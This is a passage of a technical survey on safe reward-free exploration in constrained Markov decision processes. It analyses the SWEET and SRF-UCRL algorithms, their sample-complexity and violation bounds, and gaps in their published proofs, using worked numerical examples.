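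After about H³S²A/a² episodes of exploration, RF-Express gives the agent a model that predicts every policy's expected total, for every reward or cost function, to within an error a. Once given the reward and the constraint, the agent can solve the constrained problem directly in this model, where the limit on cost is one linear inequality on occupancy measures. It does not need the additional episodes in which Miryoosefi and Jin play each policy once.

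For relaxed feasibility, the agent sets the limit in the model to τ + a. The best policy that truly satisfies the constraint has an estimated cost of at most τ + a, so the agent does not exclude it. The chosen policy has a true cost of at most τ + 2a and a true reward within 2a of the best. With a = ε/2, relaxed feasibility takes on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes for all rewards and constraints at once. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, because the lower bound of Ridel and Cohen applies to unconstrained problems, which are constrained problems whose limit is too high to matter. Relaxed feasibility therefore does not increase the leading term in the number of episodes that reward-free exploration needs.

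For strict feasibility, the agent sets the limit to τ − a, which guarantees a true cost of at most τ. To see how much reward this loses, mix the best policy with the one that has the lowest cost, giving the latter a weight of 2a/ζ. The mixture has a true cost of at most τ − 2a, so it satisfies the tightened limit in the model, and it loses at most 2aH/ζ of reward. Estimation errors add at most 2a. Choosing a = εζ/(4H) keeps the total loss below ε, and the number of episodes is of order

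H³S²A/a² ≈ H⁵S²A/(ε²ζ²).

This is S times the fixed-reward bound of Liu and colleagues, the same factor that an unknown reward adds without a constraint. But if the constraint arrives only with the reward, the agent doesn't know the margin ζ when it has to decide whether to stop exploring. It must choose in advance the smallest margin to plan for, and for constraints with a smaller margin it may have to give up more than ε in reward.

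It is less clear whether strict feasibility requires this many episodes when the reward is unknown. The lower bound for reward-free exploration contains S² but not ζ, while the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues contains 1/ζ² but only one factor of S. Both apply to an agent that must handle every reward and constraint, but together they show only that it needs at least as many episodes as the larger bound. Proving a lower bound that contains both S² and 1/ζ² would require a family of environments in which the agent has to learn whole rows of transition probabilities to the finer accuracy that a small margin requires.

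## Zero violation during exploration, given a known safe policy

An agent can cause damage while collecting data even if the policy it returns is safe. To avoid this from the first episode, it has to start with a known safe policy, because otherwise it cannot distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Huang and colleagues developed the SWEET framework (Safe Reward-Free Exploration) for this case. The agent starts with the known policy and tries others only when its data show that their expected costs are within the limit.

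*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) had already introduced a similar method, OptPess-LP, for agents that observe rewards. The algorithm maintains a set of provably safe policies and plays the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With high probability it never violates the constraint, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Huang and colleagues adopt the idea behind this safe set in SWEET, but because the agent has no reward to maximize, it plays the policy in the set whose value is most uncertain.

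### What the agent knows at the start

Rewards and costs are on the scale where the total for an episode is at most 1. Before exploring, the agent has:

- the cost function c and the threshold τ that apply during exploration;
- a baseline policy π⁰ and a margin κ, where the expected cost of π⁰ is at most τ − κ;
- the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ;
- a number Δ_min above zero that is no larger than the safety margin of any constraint in exploration or planning.

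Both the baseline and κ must be correct, since the agent plays the baseline before it has any data with which to check them.

According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), results with zero violation generally rely on two assumptions, a limit on how bad a single violation can be and a baseline with a known amount of slack. Together, these let the agent explore aggressively with a known probability. Suppose that τ is 0.3 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.1, so κ can be 0.2. In each episode, the agent could follow an unknown policy with probability 2/9 and the baseline otherwise. Even if the unknown policy always has the maximum cost of 1, the expected cost is 7/9 × 0.1 + 2/9 × 1 = 0.3, which is within the limit.

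This agent would satisfy the guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove, although two in nine of its episodes could have the maximum cost. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays during exploration has an expected cost of at most τ. This doesn't limit the realised cost of any single episode, but realised costs do average out over many episodes. In 10,000 episodes with safe policies and τ = 0.3, the probability that the total cost exceeds about 3,150 is below 1%.

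### The test for leaving the baseline

After each episode, the agent updates its model of the environment from its visit counts. If it has taken an action in a given state no more than once, it assumes that all S next states are equally likely.

For any policy π, the agent can then compute the estimated cost Ĉ(π), which is the expected cost of π in the model. It can also compute the uncertainty function U(π), an upper bound on the difference between the estimated and true values of π for every reward or cost function on this scale. The true cost of π is therefore at most Ĉ(π) + U(π).

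The agent first applies this bound to the baseline:

- If Ĉ(π⁰) + U(π⁰) ≥ τ − κ̃, the agent plays the baseline in the next episode.
- Otherwise, it may play any policy with Ĉ(π) + U(π) ≤ τ. These are the certified policies.

Here κ̃ is a fixed fraction of κ. In Tabular-SWEET, the version for environments with finitely many states and actions, κ̃ = κ/2.

With τ = 0.3, a baseline cost of 0.1 and κ = 0.2, the agent leaves the baseline once Ĉ(π⁰) + U(π⁰) falls below 0.2. Suppose the baseline has an estimated cost of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.09. The sum is 0.21, so the agent plays the baseline again. Once the estimate is 0.11 and the uncertainty is 0.06, the sum is 0.17, and the agent can play other policies whose sums are at most 0.3. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.18 and an uncertainty of 0.10 qualifies, but one with an estimated cost of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.20 does not, despite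 its lower estimate, because its true cost could be as high as 0.35.

The agent can still learn about the rejected policy by mixing it with the baseline. An even mixture has an estimated cost of 0.13 and, in the tabular version, an uncertainty of about 0.15. The sum is about 0.28, so the mixture qualifies.

The stricter threshold for the baseline leaves room for such mixtures. If the agent left the baseline as soon as its sum fell to 0.3, adding even a little of another policy could push the sum over the limit. Waiting until the sum is below 0.2 leaves a margin of at least 0.1. The wait eventually ends because the baseline's estimated cost exceeds its true cost by at most U(π⁰). The sum is therefore at most τ − κ + 2U(π⁰), and the baseline passes the test once U(π⁰) is below κ/4, or 0.05 in the example.

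With probability at least 1 − δ, U is a valid bound after every episode of the exploration phase simultaneously, so the failure probability doesn't accumulate from episode to episode. When the bound holds, every policy used for exploration is safe, because the baseline is safe by assumption and a certified policy has true cost at most Ĉ(π) + U(π) ≤ τ.

The general framework also lets the agent add random actions to its chosen policy. If the agent takes a random action instead of the policy's action with probability ε₀ at each of t steps, the expected cost changes by at most ε₀t, so the agent lowers both thresholds by this amount. The version for low-rank environments needs these random actions, but Tabular-SWEET does not.

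### Choosing a policy and deciding when to stop

The agent plays the certified policy with the highest U, which is the one whose value the model predicts least reliably. An episode with this policy should therefore improve the model where it is weakest.

Exploration ends when the baseline has passed its test and no certified policy has an uncertainty above a threshold T. The threshold is

T = Δ𝔘/2,

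where Δ is the safety margin of the exploration constraint and 𝔘 is the uncertainty that planning can tolerate. Suppose that the cheapest policy in the example has an expected cost of 0.05, so that Δ = 0.25, that every later constraint also has a margin of at least 0.25, and that ε = 0.1. Then 𝔘 is 0.005 and T is 0.000625.

T is much smaller than 𝔘 because the stopping rule covers only certified policies, but the best policy under a new constraint may be one the agent could not play during exploration.

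### From certified policies to all policies

Huang and colleagues close this gap with an argument about mixtures of policies, which requires U to be continuous and concave along those mixtures. Concavity means that a mixture following one policy with probability γ and another with probability 1 − γ has uncertainty at least as large as the weighted average of the two policies' uncertainties. A slightly shortened version of the argument follows.

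1. Let π̃ be the policy with the highest uncertainty of all, certified or not. If it is certified, its uncertainty is at most T and nothing remains to prove.
2. If it is not certified, mix it with the baseline, giving π̃ a weight of γ. At γ = 0, the sum of estimated cost and uncertainty is at most τ − κ̃. At γ = 1, it is above τ. Because the sum changes continuously, it equals τ at some weight in between. The mixture with that weight is certified, so its uncertainty is at most T.
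3. Between γ = 0 and this weight, the sum has risen by at least κ̃. Uncertainty accounts for at most T of the rise. The estimated cost accounts for at most γ, because it is linear in γ and costs lie between 0 and 1. Hence γ ≥ κ̃ − T, which is at least κ̃/2 if T ≤ κ̃/2.
4. By concavity, the mixture's uncertainty is at least γU(π̃). Therefore U(π̃) ≤ T/γ ≤ 2T/κ̃.

When exploration stops, an unsafe policy cannot have much uncertainty. If it did, a safe mixture that includes the policy would have a substantial part of that uncertainty, and the agent would have kept exploring. In the example, κ̃ is 0.1, so the factor 2/κ̃ is 20, and the uncertainty of every policy is at most 20 × 0.000625 = 0.0125.

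This bound is poor if the baseline only just meets the limit. Huang and colleagues improve it by repeating the argument with the lowest-cost policy in place of the baseline. The agent does not need to know which policy this is, since only the proof uses it. If every policy's uncertainty is at most x, the lowest-cost policy's estimated cost plus uncertainty is at most τ − Δ + 2x, which leaves a margin of at least Δ − 2x. The bound on every policy's uncertainty then becomes 2T/(Δ − 2x). With Δ = 0.25, this reduces the bound from 0.0125 to about 0.0056, and further rounds bring it close to 0.0052.

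The limit of these rounds is slightly above 𝔘. Huang and colleagues drop a factor of two in the algebra and give the limit as 𝔘, which affects only the constants in their theorem.

The improvement matters most when the baseline policy has a small safety margin κ. In the regret bound of OptPess-LP, the leading term is divided by κ, so a small margin weakens the guarantee however long the agent runs. In SWEET, the corresponding factor depends on Δ, a property of the environment, and κ mainly affects the start of exploration.

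### Planning under a new constraint

After exploration, the agent receives a reward function r\*, a cost function c\* and a threshold τ\*. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost under c\* plus uncertainty is at most τ\*. Since U bounds the error for every cost function, the chosen policy satisfies the new constraint with no violation (strict feasibility). As in the case without limits on exploration, the agent gives up some reward to guarantee this.

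The mixing argument used earlier for strict feasibility bounds the loss. If U is at most 𝔘 for every policy, the best safe policy may exceed the agent's limit by up to 2𝔘, but a mixture that gives the cheapest policy under c\* a weight of 3𝔘/Δ_min passes. The mixture loses at most that much reward, and errors in the estimated rewards add at most 2𝔘. The total is

3𝔘/Δ_min + 2𝔘 ≤ 5𝔘/Δ_min,

so the loss is at most ε if 𝔘 ≤ εΔ_min/5. In the example, the agent loses at most about 0.07 of reward, with an allowance of 0.1.

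### The uncertainty function in the tabular case

Tabular-SWEET computes U from the number of visits. It follows Ménard and colleagues in giving each state, action and step a bonus that shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of visits. On this scale the bonus is

b = 8βH/N,

where β is of order S + log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors. The expected total of these bonuses in the model is high for a policy that often enters unfamiliar parts of the environment. U is four times the square root of this total, after a truncation.

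The square root comes from the variance argument behind RF-Express. At each step, the main part of the error is of order √(variance × β/N), where the variance is of the next state's value. On this scale the variances over an episode add up to at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the main error over the episode is at most about the square root of the expected total of β/N. Ménard and colleagues proved the bound on the variances for deterministic policies. Huang and colleagues extended it to randomised policies, because the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise.

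The truncation is necessary because a rarely visited state and action can have a bonus far above 1, whereas no estimated value on this scale can be wrong by more than 1. Most algorithms cap the total separately for each action. Huang and colleagues average over the actions first and then apply the cap to the value of the state:

V̄ₕ(s) = min{1, Σₐ π(a | s) [bₕ(s, a) + α Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)]}.

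V̄ is a truncated value function. The factor α allows for errors in the model that the agent uses to compute the total. In the tabular case, α is 1 + 1/H, so compounding it over H steps gives a factor of less than e. The uncertainty function is U = 4√V̄, with V̄ taken at the start of the episode.

A two-step example shows why the order matters. In the first step, action A has a bonus of 0 and action B has a bonus of 1, and both lead to the same state. In the second step, action C has a bonus of 1 and action D has a bonus of 0. One policy takes A and then C, and another takes B and then D, so each collects a total of 1. The ordinary policy that corresponds to an even mixture of the two takes A or B with equal probability, then C or D with equal probability regardless of its first action. Its average total is also 1.

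If α = 1 and each action has its own cap, the total after A is 0.5 and the cap reduces the total after B from 1.5 to 1, so their average is 0.75. The mixture then appears less uncertain than either of the two policies, which violates concavity. If the agent averages before applying the cap, the average of 0.5 and 1.5 is 1, which the cap leaves unchanged.

### A gap in the concavity proof

Huang and colleagues state that truncated value functions are concave for any number of steps. This is true for two steps but can fail for three. The error is in their proof by induction, which replaces a capped value at the next step with an uncapped one.

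To see this, let the choice between A and B in the example lead to two different states, with a bonus of 0 after A and 1 after B. Both states lead to the final state, where the agent chooses between C and D. With α = 1, both original policies still have a truncated value of 1. For the mixture, the value is 0.5 in the state after A, and the cap reduces it from 1.5 to 1 in the state after B. The average is again 0.75, because the cap now applies to each state's value before averaging. U is 4 for each policy but only about 3.5 for the mixture. With α = 4/3, its value for three steps, the failure disappears in this example. It returns if the first move succeeds only half the time and otherwise leads to a state with no further bonuses. The truncated value is then 2/3 for each policy and 5/9 for the mixture.

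The gap does not affect safety, because the agent plays and returns only policies whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the limit. For this to ensure safety, U must be a valid bound but need not be concave. Near-optimal planning depends on concavity, because without it, low uncertainty on certified policies does not guarantee low uncertainty on all the others.

Capping each bonus instead of the running total would probably repair the proof. Let L(π) be the expected total of min{8β/N, 1/H} over an episode in the model. L is linear in the occupancy measure and at most 1. Without the truncation, the error analysis of Huang and colleagues gives the bound e√L + eHL, which is concave, so the mixing argument applies.

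The replacement would also make the policies easier to compute. Huang and colleagues count episodes and give no method for finding the most uncertain certified policy. This can be hard because the certified policies do not form a convex set. A mixture of two certified policies can have a higher uncertainty than either and fail the test. With L, the agent could fix a value, find the lowest-cost policy with that value by linear programming, and search over the single number L.

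The set of policies that are truly safe is convex, and later work uses this in planning. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm called PF-CSTRL uses a step called SafeProj to keep the expected cost of every exploration policy within the limit. It also applies SafeProj in each planning round and returns the policy whose occupancy measure is the average over those rounds. This policy is safe because the average of safe occupancy measures is also safe.

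### The theorem for Tabular-SWEET

Huang and colleagues set

𝔘 = min{ε/2, Δ_min/2, εΔ_min/5, τ/4, κ/16}

and stop exploration at T = Δ𝔘/2. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the exploration phase has an expected cost of at most τ. For any reward and constraint that arrive later, the agent returns a policy that satisfies the constraint and is within ε of the best. Exploration takes at most about

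HSA(S + log(1/δ))/(Δ²𝔘²) + HSA(S + log(1/δ))/κ²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

Only two of the five terms in 𝔘 affect its value. Since Δ_min is at most 1, εΔ_min/5 is always smaller than ε/2 and Δ_min/2. Since κ is smaller than τ, κ/16 is always smaller than τ/4. 𝔘 is therefore the smaller of εΔ_min/5, which planning requires, and κ/16, which the mixing argument requires. When ε is small, 𝔘 equals εΔ_min/5.

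The term with κ² in the denominator covers the episodes in which the agent can play only the baseline. The other term covers the exploration of certified policies. The table lists the three special cases that Huang and colleagues discuss, with δ fixed and logarithmic factors omitted.

| Case | 𝔘, up to constants | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint at all (Δ = Δ_min = κ = 1, c = 0) | ε | HS²A/ε² |
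| Constraint during exploration only | min{ε, κ} | (HS²A/Δ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²) |
| Different constraints in exploration and planning | εΔ_min | (HS²A/Δ²)(1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) |

With no constraint, the bound equals that of RF-Express on this scale. If the agent must be safe only while it explores, the leading term grows by a factor of 1/Δ², and the baseline margin appears only in a term that does not depend on ε.

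When planning introduces a new constraint, the leading term grows by a further factor of 1/Δ_min². This factor is not specific to safe exploration. The earlier bound for strict feasibility after unrestricted exploration, HS²A/(ε²ζ²) on this scale, already contains the inverse square of the planning margin ζ. The limit on exploration accounts for the remaining 1/Δ².

Huang and colleagues conclude that a safety constraint "hardly increases the sample complexity" of reward-free exploration. They treat the margins as constants. Their conclusion is reasonable for the dependence on S, A and ε, but the bound grows without limit as Δ approaches zero.

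### The number of episodes in the proof

The proof that exploration ends relies on how quickly the bonuses shrink. The bonus for a state and action at a given step shrinks with successive visits in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which sum to only about log n over n visits. The truncated values of all the policies played therefore add up to a total that grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. While exploration continues, each episode with a certified policy adds more than T²/16 to this total, because U = 4√V̄ is still above T. The number of such episodes is therefore at most about 16/T² times the total. The same reasoning limits the number of episodes with the baseline, each of which adds at least κ²/256.

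The total is larger than Huang and colleagues state. Each bonus contains a factor of H, and the sum runs over HSA combinations of step, state and action, so the total is of order βH²SA. The last line of their calculation drops one factor of H without explanation. Restoring it changes H to H² in every bound in the table. The bound for the unconstrained case then matches that of RF-UCRL and is a factor of H worse than that of RF-Express.

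The algorithm itself needs the additional episodes in some environments. Suppose there is no constraint and the agent visits every combination regularly. After n episodes, the average of the policies it has played has a total bonus of about 8βH²SA/n. The most uncertain policy has at least this much, so the agent cannot stop before n is of order βH²SA/T². A different uncertainty function might avoid this, because an earlier step of the proof bounds the main part of the error with bonuses of 8β/N, which do not contain H. The repair with L uses these smaller bonuses, which add up to about βHSA over the HSA combinations instead of βH²SA. For small T, the repair therefore appears to lower the leading term to HS²A/T².

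The factor of 1/Δ² is probably also larger than necessary. The mixing argument uses only the fact that U is concave, so a mixture with weight γ on some policy has at least γ times that policy's uncertainty. But U is proportional to the square root of V̄, so if V̄ is concave, the mixture has at least √γ times the uncertainty, which is much more when γ is small. The bound on all policies then improves from about 2T/Δ to about √(2/Δ) · T. The agent can stop at a threshold of order √Δ · 𝔘 instead of Δ𝔘, and the factor in the number of episodes falls from 1/Δ² to 1/Δ. The repair with L allows the same improvement for small ε, because the square root is then the larger part of the bound. A simple estimate also gives a factor of 1/Δ, since an agent that can safely follow a dangerous policy in only a fraction Δ of its episodes needs about 1/Δ times as many episodes to learn as much about it.

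The agent needs a value for Δ to use the stopping rule, but Δ depends on transition probabilities it does not know. Any lower bound on Δ works, because a smaller threshold only prolongs exploration. The baseline margin κ is always a lower bound, but using it loses the benefit of the repeated mixing argument, and the leading term then contains 1/κ² instead of 1/Δ².

Huang and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unknown how cautious the test would be in practice, but the constants suggest that it would be very cautious at first. In the example with τ = 0.3 and a baseline cost of 0.1, a weighted coin would allow a completely unknown policy in two episodes out of nine. But Tabular-SWEET certifies a mixture only if its uncertainty is at most about 0.2. An unknown policy has a truncated value of 1, so a mixture that gives it a weight of γ has an uncertainty of about 4√γ, even if the agent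 knows everything about the baseline. The largest weight that passes is therefore about 0.0025, or one episode in 400.

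## Exploring when no safe policy is known

An agent without a baseline policy has to find out which states are dangerous by visiting them, so a guarantee can only limit how much harm the agent does before it has learned enough to stop. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) proves such a guarantee for step-wise constraints, under which every visit to an unsafe state counts as a violation. Its algorithm for reward-free exploration, SRF-UCRL, builds on Kaufmann and colleagues' RF-UCRL. For small ε, SRF-UCRL's bound on the number of episodes is essentially the same as RF-UCRL's, but its bound on total violation grows in proportion to 1/ε.

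### Why some violation is unavoidable

In the earlier example of two environments with reversed actions, an agent with no prior information could meet an expected-cost limit of one half or more by tossing a coin to choose its action. A step-wise constraint forbids any visit to the unsafe state, so tossing a coin is not enough to satisfy it. Whatever policy the agent chooses, in at least one of the two environments it enters the unsafe state in its first episode with a probability of at least one half.

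A single visit may also not be enough to recognise the danger. Suppose each visit gives the agent a reading of the cost with noise of standard deviation 1, and the true cost is either τ or τ + g. The agent needs about 1/g² readings to tell which. If the state is unsafe, each visit adds g to the violation, so the total reaches about 1/g before the agent knows. A state just above the threshold can therefore do more total harm than one far above it, because it takes more visits to identify. The agent could avoid the state, but if the state is safe, the agent could not then plan for a reward there.

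Some earlier work on step-wise constraints assumes that the agent knows a safe action in every state, or knows which transitions are possible, but Xiong and colleagues assume neither.

### Noisy costs and optimistic estimates

In this model, the cost c(s) depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1. The agent knows the threshold τ but not the costs. Whenever it enters a state, it observes c(s) plus random noise, whose large values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The same costs and threshold apply during exploration and planning, but the agent learns the rewards, which can be as high as 1 per step, only after exploration.

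The total violation after K episodes is

C(K) = Σ max{c(s) − τ, 0}, with the sum over all T = HK steps.

It counts the states that the agent actually visits.

After N visits to a state, the agent has an average reading ĉ(s). Let L = log(SK/δ). With probability close to 1, every average is within √(2L/N) of the true cost, for all states and episodes at once. The agent flags a state as unsafe when

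ĉ(s) − √(2L/N) > τ,

which means that even the lowest plausible cost is above the threshold. As long as the error bounds hold, the agent never flags a safe state.

The average of the readings becomes accurate slowly. With 10 states, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, L is about 16, so the average may still be wrong by 0.57 (more than half the range of possible costs) after 100 visits, and by 0.057 after 10,000.

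SRF-UCRL allows a state until the data show that it is unsafe. SWEET is more cautious and excludes a policy until the data show that it is safe. Without a baseline, an agent that cautious would have no policy to start with. SRF-UCRL's optimism also keeps every truly safe policy available, which the agent needs to plan well for any reward.

### Potentially unsafe states

Avoiding unsafe states requires looking ahead, because an agent may enter a harmless state from which it can no longer be sure of staying safe. Xiong and colleagues call such states potentially unsafe and find them by working backwards from the last step.

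Let U be the set of unsafe states, and let Δₕ(s, a) be the set of states that the agent can reach with positive probability by taking action a in state s at step h. At the last step, U_H = U. At each earlier step,

Uₕ = Uₕ₊₁ ∪ {s : for every action a, Δₕ(s, a) contains a state in Uₕ₊₁}.

An action is safe at step h if none of its possible next states is in Uₕ₊₁. Every action is safe at the last step because the episode then ends. A policy is feasible if it never enters an unsafe state. Xiong and colleagues assume that the starting state is not in U₁, which means that a feasible policy exists.

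In one example, a car can be on a road, on ice or in a ditch. These states have costs 0, 0.1 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5, so only the ditch is unsafe. On the road, the car can go straight, which keeps it on the road, or turn, which takes it onto the ice. On the ice, it can brake, which puts it in the ditch with probability 0.1, or steer, which puts it there with probability 0.3. If it avoids the ditch, it returns to the road. A car in the ditch stays there. Episodes have three steps.

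| Step | Potentially unsafe states | Safe actions on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ditch | straight, turn |
| 2 | ditch, ice | straight, turn |
| 1 | ditch, ice | straight |

The ice is potentially unsafe at step 2 because both actions there can lead to the ditch at step 3. Turning at step 1 is therefore unsafe, since it would put the car on the ice at step 2. Turning at step 2 is safe because the car reaches the ice only at the last step, and the episode ends before it can slide.

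The agent does not know the sets Δₕ(s, a), so it replaces them with the sets of next states it has observed. These start empty, so every action looks safe at first. In the example, the agent rules out turning at step 1 only once it has flagged the ditch and seen both braking and steering at step 2 lead there. If it has seen only steering lead to the ditch, it treats braking as safe and continues to turn onto the ice. On average, it takes ten attempts at braking before the agent sees the car slide.

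The agent flags only unsafe states and records only transitions that can happen, so it never wrongly labels a state as potentially unsafe or excludes a safe action. A feasible policy is therefore always available.

This reasoning is correct for stationary transitions, but the model also allows transition probabilities to change from step to step, and then the recursion can exclude too many states. Suppose the agent can leave its starting state safely at step 1, but every action in the same state at step 2 may lead to danger. The state is then in U₂, and also in U₁ because U₁ contains U₂, so the condition on the starting state fails even though a feasible policy exists. Replacing the first Uₕ₊₁ in the formula with U corrects this, and the proof of the bound on the violation still works.

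### How SRF-UCRL explores

SRF-UCRL measures uncertainty in much the same way as RF-UCRL. For each state, action and step it computes

Wₕ(s, a) = min{H, M(N) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max_b Wₕ₊₁(s′, b)},

where P̂ is the estimated transition probability, N is the number of visits to that state and action at that step, and

M(N) = 2H√(2γ/N) + SHγ/N.

The factor γ is of order log(1/δ) + S, up to logarithms. If a is an action that the agent considers safe, the maximum covers only the actions b that it considers safe in the next state. Each episode has the following steps:

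1. Follow the current policy and record the cost readings and the next states.
2. Update the flags and recompute the potentially unsafe states and the safe actions.
3. Recompute W. In each state, the new policy takes the safe action with the highest W.
4. Stop if W at the starting state, for the action the new policy takes, is at most ε/2.

After exploration, the agent keeps the estimated probabilities, the observed next states and the flags. Given a reward, it computes the policy with the highest estimated value among those that use only actions it considers safe.

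The first term of M limits the error in the estimated value, as in RF-UCRL. The second term is new and covers transitions that the agent has never seen. If a next state has probability p, the agent misses it in all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). With high probability, the agent has therefore seen every next state whose probability is above about ℓ/N, where ℓ is a logarithmic factor. There are at most S other next states, so the next attempt leads to an unseen one with probability at most about Sℓ/N. An unseen transition can lead to any state, and the violation over the rest of the episode is at most H, so the expected violation from unseen transitions is at most about SHℓ/N.

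The final policy can violate the constraint by entering unsafe states that the agent has not flagged because its cost estimates are still imprecise, or by encountering a transition the agent has not seen. Xiong and colleagues show that the expected violation from each source is at most W at the starting state, so the total is at most ε when exploration stops. The policy's value is also within ε of the best feasible policy's value. As in relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may occasionally enter an unsafe state, although the best feasible policy never does.

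In a state with no safe action left, the agent ignores costs and takes the action with the highest uncertainty. On the ice at step 2, it would not prefer braking to steering, even though steering is three times as likely to end in the ditch. The bound on violation still holds, because the agent reaches such a state only after a surprise, and the bound already allows for the maximum violation in that episode. In an actual car, choosing the less dangerous action would clearly be better.

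### The number of episodes

SRF-UCRL needs at most about

(S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The second term in the first bracket is the rate for RF-UCRL, and the first comes from unseen transitions.

The proof adds up the uncertainty over all episodes. Until the agent stops, W at the starting state is above ε/2, so K episodes contribute more than Kε/2. In each episode, W is at most of the order of the expected sum of M over the steps. The part of M proportional to 1/√N adds up to about 2√n over n visits to one combination of state, action and step. There are SAH combinations sharing HK visits, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their total is of order √(SAH · HK) = H√(SAK). The part proportional to 1/N adds only about log n per combination, or SAH in total without logarithms. Including the factors in M gives

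Kε ≲ H²√(γSAK) + S²AH²γ.

K is at most of order H⁴SAγ/ε² if the first term on the right is larger, and at most of order S²AH²γ/ε if the second is larger.

Dividing one term of the bound by the other shows how much the surprises add:

(S²AH²/ε) / (H⁴SA/ε²) = Sε/H².

With 10 states, 20 steps and ε = 1, the extra term is 1/40 of the main one. With 1,000 states instead, it is 2.5 times the main one. The extra term becomes negligible once ε is well below H²/S, so between these two upper bounds, safety adds nothing to the leading term for small ε.

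Xiong and colleagues expect the variance argument behind RF-Express to remove a factor of H from their bound and to replace log(1/δ) + S with log(1/δ). The second change cannot be right for small ε, because the unconstrained problem is the special case τ = 1, and Ridel and Cohen's lower bound for that case contains S²A.

### How much violation accumulates

The theorem limits the total violation during exploration to the order of

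√(ST) + S²AH²,

again up to logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues first prove this bound for a companion algorithm, SUCBVI, which observes rewards from the start and plays the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those it considers safe. The proof does not use the rewards, so it carries over to SRF-UCRL.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single unsafe state whose cost is τ + g. After N visits, the average reading is at least τ + g − √(2L/N), so the agent's lowest plausible cost is at least τ + g − 2√(2L/N). Once this exceeds τ, the agent must have flagged the state. A state without a flag therefore satisfies

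g ≤ 2√(2L/N), or N ≤ 8L/g².

Each visit adds g to the violation, so the total for this state is at most about 8L/g. The table gives the numbers for L = 16.

| Excess over the threshold, g | Visits before the flag, at most | Violation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 12,800 | 1,280 |
| 0.02 | 320,000 | 6,400 |

When the average reading happens to equal the true cost, about a quarter as many visits are enough.

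If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, the total violation over all of them is at most 8SL/g. Xiong and colleagues state this gap-dependent bound for SUCBVI but not for SRF-UCRL, though the same calculation applies there. The bound hardly depends on how long the agent explores, since the number of episodes appears only inside the logarithm L.

Without a minimum gap, the bound must cover states that are only slightly unsafe. A state visited N times without being flagged has an excess of at most √(8L/N), so its total violation is at most √(8LN). Over T steps and S states, the sum of these violations is largest when each state is visited T/S times, which gives a bound of √(8LST).

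The term S²AH² bounds the total violation in episodes where the agent meets a next state that is not yet in its record for that action and step. The agent adds each such state to the record, which can hold at most S²AH entries. There are therefore at most S²AH such episodes, and each has a violation of at most H. In all other episodes, the agent stays out of the states it has flagged.

To see how the violation depends on accuracy, substitute T = HK with K of order H⁴S²A/ε², the leading term for fixed δ. This gives

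√(ST) = √(S · H · H⁴S²A/ε²) = √(H⁵S³A)/ε.

Halving ε therefore doubles this part of the bound. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, exploration takes 64 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and √(ST) is about 113,000. With ε = 0.1, √(ST) is about 1.13 million. The average violation per episode falls as ε shrinks, because the number of episodes grows faster, with 1/ε², but an operator who has to pay for every collision would care about the total.

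The term S²AH² does not depend on ε and equals 160,000 in this example. That is the largest violation possible in 8,000 episodes, so the theorem does not limit the violation in the first 8,000. If all unsafe states exceed the threshold by at least 0.1, this term is also the larger part of the total. With 64 million episodes and δ = 0.01, L is about 25, and the gap-dependent bound limits the violation in episodes without surprises to about 20,000.

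### Lower bounds and whether they apply

Xiong and colleagues prove two lower bounds for agents that observe rewards while they learn. The first is that any algorithm with an expected regret of at most HK/24 in every environment has an expected violation of order √(ST) in at least one. Regret is measured against the best feasible policy.

The proof uses environments in which the agent follows a tree to one of at least S/2 end states and stays there for the last two thirds of the episode. One end state is safe and has no reward. The others give a reward of 1 per step, and in a reference environment each exceeds the safety threshold by a small amount g. In each alternative environment, one of these rewarded states is exactly at the threshold and therefore safe. To keep its regret low in the alternatives, the agent must choose a rewarded state in at least half of its episodes. When g is of order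 √(S/T), an agent in the reference environment cannot gather enough readings to rule out every alternative, so it chooses rewarded states just as often there. Those visits are all unsafe, and they add up to a violation of order gT = √(ST).

The second bound, on regret, uses environments in which an unsafe state has a clearly higher reward than any safe alternative. An agent without a constraint can soon recognise this state as the best and has a regret of about T^((1−α)/2), where α can be any number between 0 and 1. An agent whose expected violation is at most of order T^(1−α) must instead find the best of many nearly equal safe options, and its regret is of order √(HST) in at least one of the environments.

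Neither theorem applies directly to reward-free exploration. The agent has no reward to maximise while it explores, so it can spend any number of episodes in the safe end state without failing at its task. It can also add harmless steps, which raises √(ST) without raising the violation. The second theorem limits regret, which is not measured in reward-free exploration.

The first construction can still be adapted. Suppose that after exploration the agent receives a reward for only one end state. If that state is exactly at the threshold, the planned policy must go there in nearly every episode. If the state exceeds the threshold by 3ε/H, the policy may go there in at most half of the episodes, because the agent stays for 2H/3 steps and always going there would cause a violation of 2ε per episode. The agent must therefore have learned which case holds, and since the reward could be for any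 end state, it must have learned this for all of them.

Distinguishing costs that differ by 3ε/H takes on the order of H²/ε² readings. In the environment where the states are unsafe, each reading adds 3ε/H to the violation, so the total is of order H/ε for each end state and SH/ε for all of them. Growth with 1/ε is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, even for an agent that ignores rewards while exploring. The upper bound for SRF-UCRL, √(H⁵S³A)/ε, is larger by a factor of √(H³SA), about 570 in the running example, so it may be possible to reduce the violation considerably.

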